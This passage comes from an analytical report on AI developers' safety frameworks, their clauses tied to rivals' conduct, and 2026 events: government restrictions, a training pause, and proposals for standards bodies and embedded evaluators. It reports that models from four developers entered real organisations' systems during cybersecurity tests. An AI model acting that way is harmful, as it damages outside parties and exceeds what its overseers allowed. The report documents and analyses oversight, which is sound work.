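OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may lower the safeguards it requires for a type of danger if another frontier developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first:

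1. rigorously confirm that this has happened;
2. conclude that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
3. publicly acknowledge the change;
4. keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information that supports this claim.

OpenAI included the fourth condition to avoid a race to the bottom, and it would prevent one kind. Suppose Alder's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and Birch's stop 60%. Under OpenAI's clause, Alder could drop to 61%. If Birch had the same clause, it couldn't respond by dropping to 50%, because it would then be less protective than Alder. But if Cedar has no such clause and stops only 20%, both Alder and Birch could drop to 21%. The least careful developer would set the minimum for everyone, unless the second condition stopped the others from following.

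That second condition is hard to judge. If criminals can already get help from Cedar's model, Alder may decide that weakening its own safeguards adds little risk. Birch can then make the same argument with two unsafe models on the market. Each step may look small, but together the steps give an attacker many more models to try and make the danger harder to reverse.

OpenAI also takes rivals into account less visibly, in its ordinary review of safeguards. When its internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is the risk that other companies' models already create. The framework doesn't attach the four conditions to this factor.

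The clause still appears to be in place, although OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework on August 18, 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's announcement didn't mention the clause. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on September 1, it still linked to the April 2025 framework, although it had written there that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On September 28, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new practices. It does not appear to have published a replacement since, so it is unclear whether the clause will survive the rewrite.

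OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, may limit how far OpenAI can use the clause. Under this framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, and the rule for accepting risk makes no exception for careless rivals. OpenAI could therefore meet all four of the clause's conditions and still violate the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

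### Rivals as the baseline

Other developers mostly take rivals into account when they decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two approaches in a report. A developer can compare its model with the world at a fixed date, as OpenAI does when it measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. Or it can measure marginal risk, the danger its model adds to what already exists. The Forum notes that a fixed comparison is consistent but could put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards.

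The table describes five companies' frameworks as they stood in 2025.

| Company | How rivals affect its safeguards | Kind of clause |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | It presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | Permission to hold back safeguards |
| Meta | It reserves the highest risk level for models that uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome, so a similar rival model could keep Meta's below that level | Permission, through the baseline |
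| Microsoft | It considers how much ability a model adds beyond existing tools, including open-weight models | Permission, through the baseline |
| Amazon | It considers how much help a model gives beyond other public research and tools | Permission, through the baseline |
| xAI | Its limits on dangerous answers and dishonesty are fixed percentages with no reference to rivals | None in those limits |

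Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to the approach Anthropic adopted a year later. At Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, a rival's release can keep a model from crossing the threshold at all. Unlike OpenAI, these companies don't promise to announce when this happens or to stay safer than the rival.

More of these clauses grant permissions than impose duties. Among these seven companies, only Anthropic has a clause that requires it to match a rival's better safeguards or to wait while it is ahead.

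### Effects in an assurance game

In the assurance game described earlier, with a 70% chance of a setback, Alder and Birch get 59 each if both are safe and 20.4 each if neither is. Alder should choose to be safe if it thinks Birch is more than 40% likely to do so.

Permission to lower its safeguards can make Alder more willing to start out safe, because doing so becomes less risky. Suppose Alder can detect halfway through the race that Birch is unsafe, and then lower its own safeguards. If payoffs change in proportion to time, Alder gets about 13 instead of the 5.4 it would get by staying safe alone. To start out safe, Alder then needs to be only 25% confident that Birch will be safe, rather than 40%.

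This works only if Alder judges Birch correctly. If Alder wrongly decides that Birch is unsafe and lowers its own safeguards, Birch may respond in kind, leaving both worse off. OpenAI's requirement to rigorously confirm the facts reduces this danger but delays the response.

Permission can also deter cheating in a prisoner's dilemma, where Birch would gain by being unsafe while Alder is safe. With the earlier payoffs for a 30% chance of a setback, cheating would be unprofitable only if Alder responded within roughly the first 30% of the race. OpenAI's clause is a weaker deterrent because the company must stay safer than the rival it is responding to.

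A duty to match better safeguards addresses the lack of trust more directly. If Birch believes Alder's promise, it knows it will get 59 by being safe and 20.4 by being unsafe, so it does better by being safe. Alder also does better by keeping the promise, since it would get only 36.5 by exploiting Birch. In a prisoner's dilemma, Alder would gain by exploiting Birch, so the promise would need a penalty for breaking it.

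Matching has a serious flaw: two developers that start with weak safeguards and promise only to match each other can keep their promises forever without improving anything. To avoid this, at least one has to strengthen its safeguards without waiting for the other. Anthropic partly does this through its unconditional commitments, but only for the safeguards it considers feasible to adopt alone.

A duty for the leader to wait does little for trust between close rivals, since it lapses when they draw level. It could still help if the leader would otherwise use its whole lead to build something more powerful. But a company behind it may see the wait as a chance to catch up, perhaps by cutting its own testing. If it catches up, the leader no longer has to wait.

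In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players based their choices partly on what their opponent had done before, much as these clauses would lead one to expect, even though the players had made no written promises. Conditional behaviour can therefore spread carelessness as well as care, and a clause that permits a developer to lower its safeguards makes only carelessness more likely to spread.

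### The trigger problem

Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors depends on strong evidence about all of them. If there are three relevant competitors, all of them safe, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of confirming this for each one, it will confirm all three only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). With six competitors, the figure falls to 26%, so Anthropic would usually lack the evidence needed to trigger the duty even though all six were safe.

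The clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards has the opposite problem, because one careless rival is enough to trigger it. Suppose there is a 20% chance, for each rival, that it releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards and that OpenAI confirms this.

| Clause | What the company must confirm | Chance with three rivals | Chance with six rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's duty to match | Every relevant rival is safe | 51% | 26% |
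| OpenAI's permission to lower | At least one rival is careless | 49% | 74% |

As the number of rivals grows, the duty becomes harder to trigger and the permission easier. This partly supports the small-group argument, since conditional restraint should work better among three companies than six. But three is still too many if the companies can't see one another's safeguards clearly. To have an 80% chance of confirming that all its competitors are safe, Anthropic would need about a 93% chance of confirming it for each of three competitors, or 96% for each of six.

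Anthropic's clause counts only competitors that have, or will soon have, a highly capable model. The chance would be 41% if the other four leading American developers all qualified, and 80% if only one did.

The chances might also not be independent. A government institute that tested every company's models to the same standard could confirm all of them together, so the overall figure might stay close to 80% however many companies there were. But a flaw in its tests would mislead everyone at once. Without a common tester, Anthropic mostly has to rely on system cards, published frameworks and outside tests of released models.

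Some of that outside evidence would have kept the duty from applying anyway. FAR.AI, for example, found that the safeguards of Google's and xAI's models took few resources to break. If those companies had been close to a highly capable model, Anthropic could hardly have claimed strong evidence that all its competitors were containing catastrophic risk.

The duty to wait while ahead requires evidence that is even harder to get. Anthropic would have to know that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, including one used only in-house. A company can test the models its rivals release, but it may not know about their in-house models and so can't test them.

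### The argument over dropping the pause

Anthropic defends version 3.0 by arguing that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also be unable to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Anthropic adds that the old policy had been hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that their risks were low. But passing didn't prove that the risks were high, and a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Such uncertain evidence made it hard to persuade rivals and governments to act. Governments were also moving slowly, and RAND had described its highest security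 level, SL5, as "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it on similar grounds. According to Williams and Freund, he acknowledged that moving away from implied promises to pause was the biggest change, but stressed how much effort even the ASL-3 protections had taken. He also thought that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Another argument for the change is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to pause or adopt very expensive safeguards.

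Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also valued the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only in-house, and explain why it is proceeding.

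They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention, while admitting to high risk in a report will attract less attention. A pause could also have persuaded others that the danger was serious. They argue that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

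They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have weakened theirs too, but Anthropic can't be responsible for all of this, because OpenAI added its clause ten months before version 3.0. The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, has long argued for binding safety standards, and how easily companies rewrote these pledges supports his position.

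Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, criticizes the idea of judging a company by its competitors. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of OpenAI's 2025 framework, he notes that other developers share several of the framework's faults but adds that "Reality does not grade on a curve." He is writing about the framework as a whole, but the remark applies well to these clauses, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen is no less dangerous when a rival's model can do it too.

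Anthropic could reply that its own restraint doesn't make the rival's model any safer. That is true, and it is a good argument against a pause that would only change which developer leads. It is a weaker argument against burdensome safeguards short of a pause, because these reduce the danger from Anthropic's own models whatever others do.

The disagreement depends mainly on how rivals would respond. If a convincing pause would lead them to slow down too, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model predicts, Anthropic gave up a useful way to influence them. If they would speed up, as can happen in Gan's model, a lone pause could make matters worse. Nobody had tested this when Anthropic changed the policy. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses and the others carry on, "has not yet arisen".

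The old promise was also useful regardless of what rivals did, because it made safety work a condition of launching a model. This helped produce the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic hopes that its new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals it will grade itself on, will create similar pressure. But missing a goal will only embarrass the company, whereas missing a required safeguard could in principle have stopped a launch.

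### Whether anyone has used a clause

No developer appears to have publicly invoked any of these clauses by late 2026. Anthropic never announced lowering its safeguards under the 2023 exception or the 2024 footnote. It rewrote the policy before reaching the levels at which it expected to need either clause. There is also no public sign that it has delayed a model or adopted a rival's safeguard because of the scenarios in the current appendix.

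OpenAI's silence is more informative, because its clause requires the company to acknowledge any use of it publicly. OpenAI may have had an opportunity to use the clause, since FAR.AI's results suggest that at least two rivals had much weaker safeguards. But it would have had to confirm that those rivals' models reached its High threshold, which the tests didn't establish. OpenAI tightened security that summer rather than lowering its requirements, after its own models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

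The baselines at Amazon, Microsoft and Meta differ in that a company can apply them without telling anyone. When a baseline keeps a model below the threshold, the company has no safeguard to lower, and outsiders see only a model that has passed its tests.

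## Incidents, government intervention and a pause, April to August 2026

Between April and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic withheld, withdrew or delayed several of their strongest models, though not under clauses about their rivals, which no developer has publicly used. Anthropic held one model back on its own judgement, and the US government restricted others. OpenAI paused part of its training because its models had carried out a break-in during a safety test.

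### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to release to the public. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic feared what attackers could do with such an ability, so it instead gave the model to organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

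Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business, all from companies that build their own models. OpenAI, Meta and xAI are not on the list. More than 40 other organisations got access. Participants could use up to $100 million in credits, and would later pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output. Partners agreed to share information and good practice with each other "to the extent they're able". By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations.

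Google could therefore use a rival's best model while the public could not. But it probably took part mainly as the owner of software that attackers would target, and it also sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. A repaired browser protects everyone who uses it, so Glasswing produced the kind of shared good that Olson's theory expects a small group to provide. Glasswing did not require Google to test its own Gemini models differently or to hold any back.

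Anthropic's decision to withhold the model is better evidence of restraint. No law required it, and Anthropic gave up general sales of its strongest model for about two months, until it released Fable 5 with new safeguards. OpenAI also limited a cybersecurity version of ChatGPT to people defending critical infrastructure, according to Pan's *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says*. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic or decided separately, but the two close rivals restricted similar products without a known agreement.

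Limiting a model's release does not always keep unauthorized users out. Members of a private online forum reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it and kept using it regularly, though not for hacking, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

### From voluntary testing to an export order

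In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that the announcement later disappeared from the department's website.

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed the ceremony for a similar policy because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

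The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model's hacking ability made it a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide, with the help of a classified test. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. Because that release would be limited, the public might wait longer. The order expressly does not authorise a licensing requirement.

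Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

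The order gave no specific reason. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it believed the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The company said it had seen a demonstration, which found a few minor flaws that were already publicly known and that other companies' models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

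The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after withdrawing it. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls this a fragile truce.

By then OpenAI had a restricted model too. Two White House offices had asked it to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI agreed, and about 20 companies got access on June 26. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House cleared a wide release after further testing and that OpenAI scheduled it for July 9, 13 days after the limited release began.

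### Whether the government did what the companies had not

Within two weeks, the government had kept finished models by both leading American developers from customers, something none of the companies' joint arrangements had visibly done. The Information reported that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was staggering the release because the government had asked it to, and that this was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. The request had no obvious legal force, but OpenAI had just watched its closest rival lose two products overnight, which probably made refusing look risky.

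Developers struggle to agree on pace because any developer outside the agreement gains the customers. Government limits can in principle solve this problem, but only if they cover every developer. The limits in June did not, and they put Anthropic in the position that developers fear when someone proposes a pause. Anthropic could not sell Fable 5 to anyone for 19 days, while OpenAI continued to sell GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws.

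A penalty also has to be predictable to make companies more careful. Suppose that a fictional company, Alder, believes officials may withdraw its model over any jailbreak, however minor. Another month of testing would give Alder little protection, since no model yet resists every jailbreak. Alder would also have a new reason to keep quiet about flaws, although the industry was supposed to be learning to share warnings. Anthropic understood that someone had reported the Fable 5 jailbreak to the government, so a warning may have led to the product's withdrawal.

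Still, the episode probably encouraged the companies to cooperate. Anthropic began discussing a common severity scale for jailbreaks with its rivals around the time the controls ended. It had a strong interest in a scale that would rate minor jailbreaks as minor. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected to the lack of a transparent process set out in law.

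Officials requested a limited release for GPT-5.6, much like Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview in April. As with safety frameworks, a company tried a practice first and the government then spread it. But no arrangement tied one developer's conduct to another's. The government dealt with each company separately, and neither could tell what the other would have to do next.

### Break-ins during safety tests

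Developers measure a model's hacking ability by having it attack simulated targets, usually without the safeguards included in the versions customers use. In 2026, models from four developers entered real organisations' systems during such tests.

| Developer | Systems entered | When | Public disclosure | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a few accounts on other services | By mid-July | July 21 | Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on July 16 |
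| Anthropic | Three organisations | From April | July 30 | OpenAI's disclosure, which prompted Anthropic to check its own tests |
| Meta | One organisation | Unclear | August 5 | The disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Google | Three companies | May | September | A *Wall Street Journal* report |

OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were responsible, warned the maker of the software involved, and began notifying the owners of the other accounts. OpenAI (2026) then published preliminary findings and added to them a week later. AI executives publicly demanded more detail than these findings gave, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune (2026).

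Anthropic began its review on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It went through 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered real systems. In the most serious case, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. On July 27, Anthropic told Irregular, the contractor involved in the tests, and tried to notify the three affected organisations. It could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) urged other developers to do similar reviews.

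Meta disclosed its incident six days later and said Irregular had run the test, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta did not name the organisation its model had entered. Irregular had also run the Google tests. Google confirmed the break-ins only after the newspaper had reported them, according to Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026).

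### Whether one company's warning reached the others

All four developers had signed the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. When a model breaks into another company without being asked to, there is a very clear case for warning the others.

There is no sign that a private warning helped. Anthropic says OpenAI's public post prompted its review, which it began two days later. If OpenAI had alerted Forum members earlier, Anthropic would presumably have started earlier. But OpenAI may have had only a few days to do so, because it first had to work out that its own models were behind the intrusion.

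OpenAI's disclosure came too late to serve as a warning for most of the other incidents. Anthropic's had begun in April and Google's had happened in May. Only Meta's might have come after the disclosure.

The larger failure was that developers did not know what their own models had done. Anthropic missed its earliest incidents for about three months, so it could not have warned other developers during that time under any sharing agreement. By Anthropic's account, Irregular hadn't noticed the problem in its tests either. If someone had caught the first case in April, a short message to the other members could have led Google to check its tests with the same contractor before May. The message might not have prevented OpenAI's incident, which arose differently.

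Google's silence is harder to excuse, although much depends on when it found out. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) says in its headline that Google kept the matter quiet "for months". If Google knew in May, it had two months to warn OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If it learned only in late July, when Anthropic alerted Irregular, a warning could no longer have prevented much, but the public still waited at least seven weeks longer than necessary. Google may have told its rivals privately.

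Irregular worked for three developers, so from July 27 it was better placed than any developer to spread the news. But it was not a member of the Forum, and a contractor's duty of confidentiality to one client can easily stop it from warning another.

Public disclosure worked quickly. Within nine days of OpenAI's post, Anthropic had searched its records, stopped the tests, told the people affected and published the result. OpenAI's post was not entirely voluntary, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating it. Anthropic's disclosure is the better example of candour, because the two victims it reached had noticed nothing and might never have found out.

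### OpenAI's pause

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let work resume gradually. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success at tasks, on the latest models it planned to release.

When OpenAI announced all this on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. The company wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended and that its safeguards worked. It had previously concentrated its monitoring on the training runs it considered riskiest, but now required monitoring for every reinforcement-learning run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. Staff were expected to stop the work if they could not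 establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. OpenAI also planned to rewrite its Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards for training and release.

OpenAI gave no restart date at the time. It restarted the large run on August 28, ten days after the announcement, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. It has not said when the hold began. If the hold on the large run began in mid-July, right after the break-in, it lasted about six weeks.

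The run was for future versions of Astra, so pausing it did not delay the version that OpenAI was about to sell. OpenAI had separately delayed that version to strengthen its safeguards against misuse, and released it on September 3, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The large run had resumed six days earlier.

The cost is uncertain. Fortune (2026) reported expert estimates of $4 million to $15 million for the computing used to investigate the break-in. Even the higher figure is less than OpenAI planned to spend on computing every three hours in 2026. The delays to research probably cost much more, but work on customer products and other research continued, so OpenAI could use at least some of the idle computing power for that work.

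### Whether any rival paused too

No rival publicly joined the pause. On August 14, four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both companies were slowing some releases or limiting them to selected partners, but "neither is stopping." Anthropic had halted its cybersecurity evaluations in July, a much narrower step than holding back a training run. Google, Meta and xAI announced nothing comparable.

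In August, one developer paused briefly and on a small scale, while others, including Anthropic, carried on. Anthropic had feared this situation when it dropped its own promise to pause. It continued because it judged its safeguards good enough. They may have been, but outsiders could not check either company's judgement.

OpenAI's pause shows that a leading developer can hold back its largest run for weeks without a rival's agreement and remain competitive. It is weaker evidence that the company would make sacrifices for safety, because OpenAI had selfish reasons to secure its laboratory whatever its rivals did. It had just broken into another company, and a second incident could have been ruinous. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have followed without a pause. OpenAI was also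 preparing to sell shares to the public.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, was more hopeful. She argued that pacing means giving developers "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, so a short pause can be sufficient. By that measure, the ten days between the announcement and the restart were enough if the new safeguards were ready. But OpenAI itself set the standard, judged that it had met it and decided when to resume, with a major launch a few days away. Freedman expected market pressure and the difficulty of verifying a model's alignment to determine how long such restraint lasts.

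Six weeks is also too short to show much about how rivals respond. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model predicts that rivals would slow down to match a convincing commitment. No rival visibly slowed down or sped up during OpenAI's pause. A rival that learned on August 18 that OpenAI's largest run was on hold had ten days to change its plans before the run resumed.

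## The call for a slower pace and the planned standards body, from July 2026

OpenAI paused part of its training in the summer of 2026 and decided for itself when to resume. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already proposed a body that could make some of these decisions instead of the companies. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the whole industry to slow down. Several rivals agreed within days but promised much less than he had asked for.

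### Hassabis's proposal

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a US standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would be similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers. AI companies would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Any developer whose model scored high enough on the body's benchmarks would count as a "Frontier Lab".

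At first, these developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test each model's skill at cyberattacks and biology, and look for signs of deception or attempts to bypass safeguards. Developers would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, since a company that knows the questions can train its model to pass. Once the tests proved reliable, every frontier model would have to pass them before release in the United States. The rule could cover foreign and open-weight models, but weaker models from startups and universities would be exempt.

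Hassabis added that the body could coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs" if the situation became serious enough. This is a far larger power than testing, but in the proposal he gives it half a sentence and doesn't explain who would call a slowdown or check that companies complied.

In *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, Peers lists OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the supporters of Hassabis' proposed standards body. Amodei and Altman also had their own plans, and Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) found that they and Hassabis all wanted outside tests before release and a body that could limit access to models it considered too dangerous. Hassabis hoped to have the new body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*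 (2026).

Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers wrote in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that society may need "the option to buy time". The blogger Reece (2026) quoted the letter on July 28.

### Where FINRA gets its powers

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses them, watches the markets for insider trading and resolves disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, but its power comes from the law. Most firms that trade securities for the public must join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. A broker that FINRA expels generally can't keep serving the public.

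According to Fortune (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulators and oversee them. Bloomberg reported that the SEC would oversee the planned AI standards body. Congress would probably have to extend the SEC's authority first, because that authority covers the securities business, not AI.

A standards body with no law behind it could not force companies to join or to follow its rules. Suppose a fictional company, Alder, joins, and the testers find that its new model can break into hospital networks. If Alder releases the model anyway, the body can publish its findings or expel Alder, but Alder can keep selling the model. Expulsion would hurt Alder if large customers or insurers insisted on certified models, so the body would depend on them to enforce its rules. Alder's rival, Birch, could avoid the tests altogether by not joining.

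Having few members makes this worse. FINRA has roughly 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one and lose little revenue. If three AI developers split the cost of a standards body equally, any company it wanted to discipline would be paying a third of the body's budget.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Other developers, including Anthropic, had had milder incidents, and Amodei wanted each of them to act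 as if the Hugging Face break-in had been its own.

Amodei was also under pressure from inside Anthropic. A few days before the essay appeared on September 12, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the company and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026).

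The essay calls on developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, but not to stop training. It defines pacing as companies taking adequate time to make models safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. The 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense to Amodei because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of later ones. That argument is reasonable for laboratory research but less convincing for institutions, which also take time to build. The Frontier Model Forum needed 20 months just to agree on how its members could warn one another.

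The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer gives a resident team from an outside organisation ongoing "employee-like access". The team checks that the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps to assess both finished models and the way the company trains them. Amodei compares these evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.
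2. Coordination among democracies. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, bearing in mind how hard it is to verify compliance. Nolan reports that Amodei suggested starting with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

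Anthropic committed to taking the first step alone and immediately by letting outsiders watch it, and it asked governments to make other developers do the same. It only proposed the second step, limits on progress, which Amodei wrote would require the whole industry.

### What rivals endorsed

Altman replied the same day. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", called resident evaluators "a great idea" and added, "we will do the same". He did not mention limits on progress, common standards or talks with authoritarian governments. Stan reports that Altman went further on September 23, telling the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down.

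Musk also quickly agreed with Amodei's assessment, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) also names Hassabis as a supporter, but reports no promise from him or Musk about what their companies would do.

| Company | Position in September 2026 | Kind of statement | Condition |
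|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It will give resident evaluators employee-like access | Commitment | None |
| Anthropic | All frontier developers should slow their capability gains | Proposal | Other developers take part, with government help |
| OpenAI | It will give evaluators the same access | Commitment with no date | None stated |
| OpenAI | It will slow down | Broad commitment | None reported |
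| Google DeepMind | It supports a slowdown, which a standards body could coordinate | Sentiment and proposal | A common body exists |
| xAI | Musk agrees with Amodei | Sentiment | None stated |

Cheng (2026) writes in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that the major developers rarely agree on something so critical. But their agreement is weak evidence of what they would do, because a company that hoped to gain from its rivals' restraint could endorse a slowdown in the same words.

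### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The promise about evaluators is easier to check. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. It wants evaluators to have expertise in frontier models and hold no shares in the company they assess.

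Anthropic can require METR to remove any non-public information from what it publishes, although METR can disclose that it removed information and whether its findings depended on it. Nolan had reported broader terms in September, under which evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control.

On November 5, METR published its first study under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators reported that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

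That is a respectable reason, and not only a commercial one, because rivals who learned exactly how Anthropic had sped up its research could do the same, which is the opposite of pacing. But withholding the details means readers must trust METR on much of the argument. An arrangement like this could still support a deal between rivals, since a resident evaluator, like a government institute, could confirm that a company had kept to an agreed limit without revealing its methods.

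METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) partly disagrees with Anthropic. It accepts the company's view that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. This finding came out almost four months after July 15, too late to help decide what to do with the models at the time. Evaluators now work inside the company, so they should be able to raise such doubts sooner.

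It is unclear whether OpenAI has given anyone comparable access. Altman promised more details soon, and Huo found that OpenAI was expanding its work with outside evaluators, but evaluators can test a model for weeks without working in the company's offices or seeing how it trains its next model. The leaders of Google and xAI made no equivalent promise in their first replies.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

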